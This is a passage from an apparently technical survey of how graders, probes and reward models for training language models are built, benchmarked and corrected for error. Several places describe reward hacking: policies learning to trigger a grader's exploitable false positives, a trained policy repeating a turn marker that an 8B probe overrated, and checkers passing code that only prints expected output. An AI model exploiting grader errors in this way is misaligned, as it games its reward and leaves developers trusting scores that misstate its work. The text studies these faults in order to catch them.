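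The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only method trained on GPT-4o labels. Xie and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the models on those labels. This raised the score of the 1.7B model's written verdicts to 0.708, still well below the probe. On a second dataset, where every rubric had six criteria in a fixed format, the fine-tuned 1.7B model beat the probe, with a weighted accuracy of 0.902 against 0.875.

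The team then varied the number of training questions for the 1.7B probe. Each question has two responses with about 7.5 criteria each, which gives about 15 labels per question.

| Training questions | Approximate labels | Macro-F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 750 | 0.767 | 0.747–0.785 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 0.805 | 0.787–0.820 |
| 250 | 3,800 | 0.818 | 0.801–0.834 |
| 500 | 7,500 | 0.828 | 0.811–0.843 |
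| 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.834 | 0.818–0.849 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 questions added only 0.029. However, the 15 labels for each question all concern the same two responses, so the 1,500 labels for 100 questions carry less information than 1,500 unrelated examples would. The table also leaves out the 200 development questions, which supply about 3,000 more labels. The lowest labelling cost Xie and colleagues give for these experiments is $2.91, which at their price per label covers about 300 questions, not 100.

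Most design choices made little difference. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network gave a score of at most 0.840, and every layer from the 16th to the last (the 28th) gave between 0.828 and 0.841. But averaging the hidden states of all tokens, instead of using only the last token's, lowered the score to 0.761.

### Training a policy against a probe

For the training reward, Xie and colleagues fitted a new 1.7B probe using 500 responses, 50 of them for development. The 3,766 labels came from GPT-4o and cost about $2.43. The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 800 steps, sampling four responses to each of eight questions per step. The reward was the weighted average of the probe's probabilities over the criteria. GPT-4o scored the trained policy on 100 held-out questions, and the team repeated the experiment with other judges.

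| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

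The policy trained with the 1.7B probe clearly improved. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, members of the research team preferred it 72 times and the untrained model 6 times. The probe's advantage over the 8B judge's written verdicts, 0.643 against 0.594, is much less certain. The intervals overlap, and the evaluator was GPT-4o, which may have favored the probe because the probe, unlike the 8B judge, had learned to predict GPT-4o's verdicts.

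The saving in computation is clearer. The probe used 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25.0 for the 8B judge. Total training time fell less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging runs in parallel and the rest of training takes as long as before. The run needed about 190,000 criterion judgements, which would have cost roughly $120 at the price the team paid per GPT-4o label. For the 5.3 million responses in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, the same calculation gives about $26,000.

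The 4B and 8B probes agreed with GPT-4o more than the 1.7B probe did but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly every response the maximum reward. At step 800, they examined eight groups of four responses. The 8B probe scored every response above 0.95. Its scores had an average standard deviation within each group of 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the 8B model's written verdicts.

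Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a gap of 0.0005 can move the policy as much as a gap of 0.5, even if the smaller gap is only noise. The agreement scores could not reveal this problem because they depend only on whether p is above or below the cut-off.

This explanation is plausible, but little data supports it. The team did not examine the 4B probe's rewards, and the intervals for the 1.7B and 4B policies overlap widely. The samples also come from late in training, when the policy may already have learned to write responses that the 8B probe overrates. One response from that policy repeated the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o scored it zero.

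### What the probe copies

All the labels came from GPT-4o, so the experiment shows that a probe can learn to copy a large judge from few labels, but not that a few human judgements would be enough. The probe also learns GPT-4o's mistakes. A human check of 600 GPT-4o verdicts on the second dataset found 90.9% weighted agreement, with most disagreements on qualities such as clarity and completeness. When GPT-5 regraded about 100 responses, its macro-F1 against GPT-4o was 0.853. The 1.7B probe's 0.835 comes from a different sample but is close to this agreement between two large judges, which may partly explain why additional labels helped so little.

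A scorer can be trained to copy a judge without any correctness labels. *FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to estimate the probability that a coding agent's work would pass hidden tests, then trained a small scoring layer to reproduce those estimates from the model's 24th layer. It trained on 1,600 attempts at 200 tasks, without pass or fail labels. On 100 new tasks with about eight attempts each, the scorer picked a passing attempt 74.6 times on average, compared with 74 for the full model and an expected 54.9 for random choice. The scorer uses only two-thirds of the model's layers, but its picks were not meaningfully better than the full model's.

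The probe's agreement with GPT-4o also fell on unfamiliar responses. When Xie and colleagues added responses to the test questions from two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and left the probe unchanged, macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Half of the enlarged test set was the original responses, so agreement on the new ones alone was probably even lower.

Moving to another subject had a smaller effect. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. The medical probe scored 0.702 on science, compared with 0.754 for the science probe.

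### Other ways to use a few labels

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses at most 130 examples and trains no weights. The method runs the examples through a model and averages the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. A search then selects the heads that help most with the task. To score a new response, the method inserts the averages at those heads, prompts the model with the question of whether the response meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

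On RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 72.0% to 77.2%. Putting eight examples in the prompt gave 74.6%, and GPT-4o scored 87.6% without the method. On the hard chat questions, the method scored slightly below the unmodified Qwen model. The researchers also built a test in which GPT-4o-mini made wrong responses longer, more structured or more positive in tone. With 80 examples of each bias, the method outperformed GPT-4o on this test. This suggests that a few labels can correct a bias the developer already knows about, though finding an unknown bias is a separate problem.

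Developers can also use labels from some questions to predict labels for others. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained policies with correctness labels for only 20% of the responses. They linked questions, reasoning and answers in a graph and connected similar questions to each other. They trained a neural network on the labelled part of the graph to predict whether an answer was correct, and used its predictions as rewards for the other 80% during reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over ten benchmarks.

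| Reward for the unlabelled 80% | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (responses discarded) | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Fine-tuned 3B classifier | 63.3 | 75.7 |
| Vote of the most similar labelled questions | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| MemReward | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True labels | 70.5 | 79.1 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that MemReward reached 96.6% of the full-label score with the smaller model and 97.3% with the larger. But simply discarding the unlabelled responses reached 89.0% and 95.6%, so MemReward closed 69% of the remaining gap for the smaller model and 39% for the larger. Standard label propagation, which passes labels between similar questions by a fixed rule, scored 76.0% on the larger model, the same as the vote. The labelled and unlabelled questions came from the same datasets, which makes the predictions easier than they would be on new kinds of problem.

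If a judge already exists, the developer can use human ratings to correct its output. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) asked a language model nine questions about each conversation with an AI system, on qualities such as naturalness and conciseness, and recorded the probability of every possible answer. A small neural network then predicted each human rater's ratings from these probabilities. Some of its parameters were specific to each rater, because people disagree. For overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4, the typical error was below 0.5, about half that of the uncorrected model.

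Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (*Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, 2026) instead fit a regression on the judge's score and written rationale. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, 2025) model the gap between judge and human as a linear function of measurable sources of disagreement. In all three approaches, the language model reads the text and the human ratings are used only to adjust the result.

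In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 17 candidate judges for a task, added existing metrics, and used regression to find and weight the five that best predicted human ratings. Performance levelled off at about 80 ratings on the three datasets where they varied the number. Agreement with human ratings was modest. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 across five tasks. Without ties, a τ of 0.38 means that the scorer orders 69% of pairs as people do.

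With 57 training examples of product descriptions, the method reached a τ of 0.38, while a smaller language model fine-tuned to predict the ratings reached 0.05. With only 37 ratings of travel plans, τ depended on the judge and was 0.37 with Qwen3-32B but −0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. Ryan and colleagues warn that a regression with many candidate metrics and few ratings can select metrics that fit by chance.

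The method also replaced a true reward in improving the instructions of an airline-service agent. From 200 labelled attempts at 25 tasks, it built a scorer that helped raise success on 25 other tasks from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% using the true reward. The difference between 72% and 68% is within the variation between runs. Because only the instructions changed, the agent had less opportunity to exploit the scorer than it would have had if reinforcement learning had changed the model's weights.

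### When few labels suffice

A few hundred to a few thousand labels can be enough when the frozen model already represents the distinction and the responses to be graded resemble the labelled ones. Some distinctions need more data. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) trained all 210 million parameters of a verifier on up to a million labels generated by another model. For multiple-choice and mathematics answers, 100,000 labels worked as well as a million. For questions about a passage, more labels kept helping, because the verifier often has to understand the passage as well as compare the answer with a reference. The smallest training set tested had 100,000 labels, so the minimum for this approach is unknown.

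Twenty examples per category can be enough for a rough filter. Marcovitz (2026), in *Signals and Queries*, fitted logistic classifiers that select which of 36 airline policies apply to a customer's message. Each was trained on ten matching and ten non-matching messages written by a language model. Against a judge's labels, the classifiers found 91–93% of the relevant policies, but only about a third of the policies they selected were relevant. Real messages scored lower than the invented examples, so Marcovitz had to use a lenient cut-off. Such low precision is acceptable when another model checks the selection afterwards, but a reward with the same precision would mostly reinforce wrong responses.

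When a scorer is used to train a policy, the coverage of its labels matters more than their number. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the highest-scoring one falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. Their error bound applies to the kinds of difference between responses that appear in the training pairs. A response that annotators rarely compared can receive too high a score by chance, and a policy that maximises the score will choose it.

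Their remedy is to subtract more from a response's score when the data leave that score more uncertain. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The exact subtraction is hard to compute for a neural network, but they argue that the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model serves a similar purpose. A developer can also buy labels for responses that the policy starts to produce during training, and will need separate labels to test the grader either way.

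## How a grader is tested before use

A developer tests a grader by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels on responses like those it will score. The developer samples responses from the policy, obtains these labels, estimates the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates, and then searches for responses that the grader misjudges. Published grader benchmarks take less work to use, but they contain other models' responses to other questions.

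### Responses and trusted labels

The test responses should come from the policy to be graded, since a grader that does well on one model's writing can do worse on another's, as Xie and colleagues' probe did. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes such a test of programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, that check a policy's counterexamples to mathematical statements. Judging the programs' code was slow and largely subjective, because the programs take shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but correct on the cases that arise. The researchers gave that up and checked the programs' decisions on real policy outputs instead, confirming 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections.

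The audit's reported false-accept rate is 2.0%, or 2 of the 101 accepted responses. The false positive rate is instead the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, so it also depends on how often the checker accepts. If the checker accepts 10% of the policy's responses, the audit implies a false positive rate of about 0.2%. If it accepts 90%, the implied rate is about 15%, because there are fewer wrong responses and more of them are accepted. A developer can avoid this problem by labelling a random sample of the policy's responses, or by weighting acceptances and rejections by their real frequency.

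The labels should come from people who can't see the grader's verdict. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two annotators independently compared 200 computed outputs with reference outputs, without access to the checker's decisions. Their labels also helped locate the checker's faults. It accepted two circuit outputs that were off by one unit, because the difference fell within its tolerance. All six of its false rejections were geometric surfaces that matched the reference but used a different mesh.

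Agreement among language-model judges can reduce human labelling. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, had people label 506 judgements about whether a response met a criterion. When four judges from different model families agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time and the best single judge 79.9%. Two further models then read the judges' reasons, and the verdicts they agreed on were right 85.4% of the time.

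A developer could have human reviewers check mostly the cases on which the judges disagree, but should include some unanimous ones, because judges can share the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which the errors of nine frontier judges were so correlated that their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### How many responses to label

Suppose a grader accepts none of the n wrong responses in a test. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

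p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3 / n

With 300 wrong responses, p is 0.99%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. People have to label more than n responses, because they must also read correct responses to find the wrong ones.

| Wrong responses, none accepted | Upper bound on the false positive rate | Labels needed if the policy is right 50% of the time | Labels needed if it is right 90% of the time |
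|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 60 | 300 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,000 | 10,000 |

When the grader makes errors in the test, a Wilson interval gives a range for its true error rate. This is a standard interval for proportions that remains accurate when the counts are small. If a grader accepts 6 of 300 wrong responses, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. For the counterexample checkers, 2.0% of acceptances were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 6.9%.

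These calculations assume independent responses, but a checker that misreads one answer to a problem will probably misread the policy's other answers to it. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight responses to the same problem, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means all eight fail together. The usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.53, or 4.71. With this adjustment, 300 wrong responses in groups of eight count as about 64 independent ones, and a clean result puts the upper bound on the rate at 4.6% instead of 1%. Part of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the problems, so the adjustment could be too large. Labelling only one response per problem makes the adjustment unnecessary.

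Even a valid bound applies only to responses like those in the sample. The policy will change during training and may start to produce a kind of wrong response that was too rare to appear in the sample.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, so it depends on the mix of correct and wrong responses as well as on the grader. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 responses, 900 of them correct. A grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate. A grader that rejects 12% of correct responses and accepts 2% of wrong ones is 89% accurate, although only the second grader is useful.

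Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader's verdicts would match the labels if the verdicts were shuffled at random among the responses. The grader that accepts everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time, and chance agreement is also 90%, so its κ is 0. The other grader accepts 79.4% of responses, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.794 + 0.1 × 0.206, or 73.5%, and its κ is 0.58.

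Youden's J is one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

| Grader and mix of responses | Accuracy | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything, 90% correct | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Errs on 2% of wrong and 12% of correct responses, 90% correct | 89% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| The same grader, 50% correct | 93% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

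The grader's κ rises from 0.58 to 0.86 when only the mix of responses changes, whereas J stays the same. κ is therefore suitable for comparing graders on one set of responses, while J is better for predicting how a grader will behave on another set. Some benchmarks report balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J) / 2 and is the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected.

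Agreement between people, or between people and machine labels, also needs to be corrected for chance. Pan, Lin and colleagues had two annotators check 160 of the labels in their benchmark. The annotators agreed with 85.0% of them, but chance agreement was about 50%, so κ was 0.70.

### Correcting a benchmark score

Once a developer knows both error rates, they can estimate what a policy's score would have been with a perfect grader. If t is the true share of correct responses, the grader accepts (1 − false negative rate) of these and also accepts some of the remaining 1 − t. The observed score is therefore

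observed = t × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − t) × false positive rate

Solving for t gives

t = (observed − false positive rate) / J

Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or 0.502. If it marks 60% of a policy's answers correct, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.336) / 0.502, or about 53%. The rule-based checker on the same problems has rates of 0% and 10.4%, so an observed 60% would be corrected to 67%.

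The language-model verifier also shrinks differences between policies. Its scores range from 33.6%, when every response is wrong, to 83.8%, when every response is correct, so a gap of 10 points between two observed scores corresponds to a true gap of about 20. It overstates true scores below 67% and understates those above.

Correction widens the uncertainty by the same factor. On 500 problems, an observed 60% has a sampling error of about ±4 points, which becomes almost ±9 after division by J. The corrected score also depends on error rates that are themselves estimates. If the real false positive rate were 38.6% instead of 33.6%, the corrected score would be 47%.

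The rates must also fit the policy and problems being scored. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A developer who used rates from an easy test set would badly undercorrect a score on a hard one. Two policies that format their answers differently may also need separate corrections. A corrected score below 0 or well above 100% shows that the rates do not fit.

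### Testing checkers with generated cases

A random sample may contain no example of a rare fault, so developers also construct test cases. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested programs that check mathematical answers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers. Some rewrites kept the mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection was a false negative and nobody had to label it. Other rewrites changed the value, so any acceptance was a false positive. The 43 kinds of rewrite produced 307,420 verdicts.

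| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String-matching rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |

The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so a published benchmark score may depend on a setting that the paper reporting it does not mention. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections under the default settings. Adding a full stop to the end of an accepted expression could cause Math-Verify to reject it.

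The last column separates rejections from crashes. The checker that compares answers in three stages accepted every equivalent answer it could parse and failed only on inputs it could not parse. If crashes were counted as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of zero.

The same checker had a more serious fault in its numerical comparison, which allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000. When the reference answer was 10,000 or more, the checker accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. It rejected all such answers when the reference was smaller. The false positive rate on these off-by-one cases averaged 16.0%, but this average does not show the threshold and depends entirely on how many reference answers of 10,000 or more the test contains.

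Policies do not produce all these rewrites equally often, so the acceptance rates do not estimate how often the checkers would reject a real policy's correct answers. A policy could do much worse than the table suggests if it always ends its answer with a full stop, or much better if it never does. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of input that it claims to handle, which required some judgement. About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic, but excluding them left the lowest and highest acceptance rates at 57.5% and 88.3%.

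*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many generated inputs. Ray's system alters responses in known ways, gives each to a loose checker and a strict one, and records the cases that only the loose checker accepts. A developer can inspect these cases, add a rule and run the test again on new cases.

For arithmetic problems, the loosest checker accepted any response in which the right number appeared first, and it passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to none. For code, the checker at first accepted programs that just printed the expected output, and it passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to none. These results show which repairs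 removed which errors, but not how common such faults are, because Ray wrote the faults into the checkers on purpose.

The system also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses and rejected none of 40 correct ones. All ten mentioned the right value in passing but lacked the marked final answer that the strict checker required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the developer's rules. A checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60 wrong responses but could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A JSON validator, which checks structured data such as a model's calls to software tools, accepted none of 80 wrong calls because it could not parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting the false positive rate together with the share of responses that the checker can parse.

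Language-model judges need a further check, because many of them can be led to accept responses with no meaningful content.

### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two groups published benchmarks named VerifyBench in 2025. In both, the grader receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and must classify the response as correct or incorrect.

For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources, and responses from 22 models. At least two people labelled each response, and a third resolved disagreements. The standard test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, so a grader that accepts or rejects everything scores 50%. The hard test has 1,000 responses on which five strong language models split three to two. Of these, 709 are wrong, so a grader that rejects everything scores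 70.9%.

| Grader | Standard test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everything | 50.0 | 70.9 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |

GPT-4o scores well as a verifier on the standard test, but on the hard test it is barely more accurate than a program that always answers "wrong". The hard test was defined by disagreement among five models, including Qwen3-32B, and this lowers Qwen3-32B's score on it. Math-Verify scores poorly on the standard test mainly because half the questions are multiple choice or have answers in words, which it was not built to compare. It scores 85.6% on numerical answers.

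Graders often made mistakes on answers that listed several values in a different order from the reference answer, and on correct formulas that were not simplified. When Qwen3-32B graded without the reference answer, its accuracy on the standard test fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on responses to 3,989 university- or competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model QwQ-32B wrote all the responses, which average 4,553 tokens, and 45% of them are correct. In one part of the test, graders read the full response and had to answer within eight tokens. The best of the trained verifiers, xVerify-9B-C, was 91.0% accurate and accepted 84.8% of correct responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model prompted as a judge, was 83.5% accurate but accepted 93.7% of correct responses. Since 45% of the responses are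 correct, these figures imply false positive rates of roughly 4% for xVerify-9B-C and 25% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The trained verifier therefore looks better for training, where rewarding wrong responses is a serious problem, but it is also strict, and it rejected 46% of the correct responses in mathematics. Models that write out their reasoning gave no valid verdicts within the eight-token limit, so this part of the test does not measure how well they judge when they have room to reason.

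*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had reported much higher scores, with every version of its verifier more than 95% accurate on two test sets. The verifiers were trained on responses from 15 models to questions from 17 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled every response twice, and people checked the mathematics and the cases where the two labels differed. People labelled all of the test data. One test set resembled the training data, while the other used seven new benchmarks and added responses from four new models.

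xVerify's worse results on Li and colleagues' benchmark are more likely due to the difficulty of the questions than to unfamiliar writing alone, since QwQ-32B was among the four new models. A developer who relied on the 95% figure would not have expected the verifier to reject nearly half the correct answers to advanced mathematics problems.

### Tests of rubric judges and reward models

*RubricEval* tests whether a judge can decide if a response meets a single criterion. It has 3,486 such decisions, taken from real responses to instructions with criteria that people wrote or checked. Pan, Lin and colleagues sorted the decisions by difficulty. A decision went into the easy set if four judges disagreed when marking a whole list of criteria but agreed when considering one criterion at a time. If the judges still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their reasons, and the decision went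 into the hard set if those two models agreed.

GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one, which corresponds to a J of only 0.12. On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% and o3 scored highest at 84.8%, but o3 had helped decide the right answers. Since people disagreed with 15% of the labels they checked, scores in the mid-80s may be close to the highest the test can measure. All these models are now at least a year old, so the low scores do not show how well current judges can do.

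Reward models need a different kind of test, because their scores have no natural cut-off. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether the reward model gives the highest score to the one good response among four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance to the question, and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these last questions, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

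About 70% of the prompts came from unreleased conversations with real users. This reduces the chance that a reward model has already seen them, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 common benchmarks for language models. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on relevance but 66.3% on precise instructions and 77.6% on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5% but scored 89.8% on mathematics. The subject scores are therefore more useful than the average to a laboratory training a reasoning model.

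### Judging research proposals

Trusted labels are hard to obtain when no answer key exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, which is little better than chance. Keeping only revised preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence raised this to 68%. The team then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on these was 77%. The estimate takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher, so the two scores may come from different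 people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on that many pairs, so this is weak evidence that the model has any ability to choose between the proposals. It is stronger evidence that the model does worse than the researchers. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. The team found some signs that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it.

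Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. This test is too small to rank the models, and reducing the margin of error from 10 points to 5 would take about 385 pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objects that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

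A choice between two proposals cannot show whether a judge is too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models whether a single proposal is sound. On 327 proposals labelled by experts, models approved an average of 91.2% of the sound ones and 64.8% of the unsound ones, a difference (J) of 0.26. With a harsher prompt, they rejected about 85% of the unsound proposals, but macro-F1 rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, which suggests that they also rejected many sound ones. The prompt mostly made the models stricter and did less to improve their ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

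### From test scores to training value

Large differences in graders' test accuracy seem to affect training. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using five graders in turn. The policy improved more with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, which score 94.8% and 92.0% on the standard VerifyBench test, than with weaker graders. Some of the weaker graders left the policy worse than before training. Five graders are enough to show that a bad verifier does harm, but too few to establish that a 95% verifier trains a better policy than a 92% one.

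*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. RewardBench 2 was partly a response to this problem, and its scores correlate well with results in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues found the scores helpful but insufficient. A policy could do significantly worse when its reward model came from a different family of base models than its own, so the reward model with the highest score was not always the best choice.

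Test accuracy and training results may also favor different formats for a rubric judge. Pan, Lin and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they considered one criterion at a time than when they marked the whole list together. Gunjal and colleagues trained better policies with a judge that read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. The studies used different tasks, and a single rating is not the same as a list of verdicts. Still, a developer who chose the format by test accuracy alone might have picked the one that trained the weaker policy. The developer could test the choice directly by doing a short training run with each candidate and having the results scored by people or by a grader that supplied none of the rewards.

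## What a grader's errors do to the model trained on it

Random grading errors usually slow training without changing its direction. But an error that the policy can learn to trigger may ruin the policy, even if the error is rare at first. Developers can therefore predict little from error rates measured before training unless they also know what kind of errors the grader makes.

### How random errors weaken the signal

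Suppose a grader's false positive rate (FPR) applies equally to every wrong response, and its false negative rate (FNR) equally to every correct one. If the true reward r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the grader gives on average

expected reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r = FPR + J × r

A wrong response earns FPR on average and a correct one earns FPR + J, so the average difference between them shrinks from 1 to J. GRPO removes the constant FPR when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

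GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected advantage of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by

gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of all responses that the grader accepts. With a perfect grader and a policy that is right 25% of the time, σ is 0.433 and the gap is 2.31. This is the difference between the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 in the primes example.

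The table shows the formula's results for three graders whose error rates Gupta and Joshi collected: the rule-based checker and the language-model verifier from the 500 competition problems, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model with a cut-off.

| Grader | FPR | FNR | J | Gap, policy 25% right | Gap, policy 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.31 | 3.33 |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 2.15 | 2.27 |
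| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.23 |
| Reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 1.58 | 1.18 |

The rule checker ranks first in both columns, but the other two swap second and third place. False positives do the most damage while the policy is usually wrong, because there are many wrong responses to accept, but false negatives matter more once the policy is usually right. J doesn't reflect this shift because it weights the two error rates equally, whatever the mix of right and wrong responses.

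Two graders with similar J can also differ greatly in the share of their rewards that goes to wrong responses. In the primes example, more than half of the language-model verifier's rewards went to wrong responses, whereas only 9% of the reward model's would. The 2.0% figure may not hold in training, because it comes from a test in which the wrong responses were artificially corrupted.

The formula assumes that nothing in a response affects the chance of an error, which is true of few real graders. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on a property of the question or the response. Some systematic errors belong to particular tasks, such as a wrong entry in the answer key or a test suite that misses one bug. The policy may earn rewards from these errors, but it can't reproduce them on other tasks. An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger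 in almost any response, for example by adding a certain word. False negatives can also be systematic, and the policy can often learn to avoid them.

### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues follow the share p of a policy's responses to a problem that are wrong. In their model of GRPO, this share changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is 0, it stays put on average, and if J is negative, it rises towards 1. Noise then affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

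The derivation leaves out the cap on updates and the penalty for leaving the reference model, and its endpoint assumes unlimited training. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python, corrupting the test verdicts at different rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But the runs lasted only two passes through the data, and the runs with corrupted verdicts ended with lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

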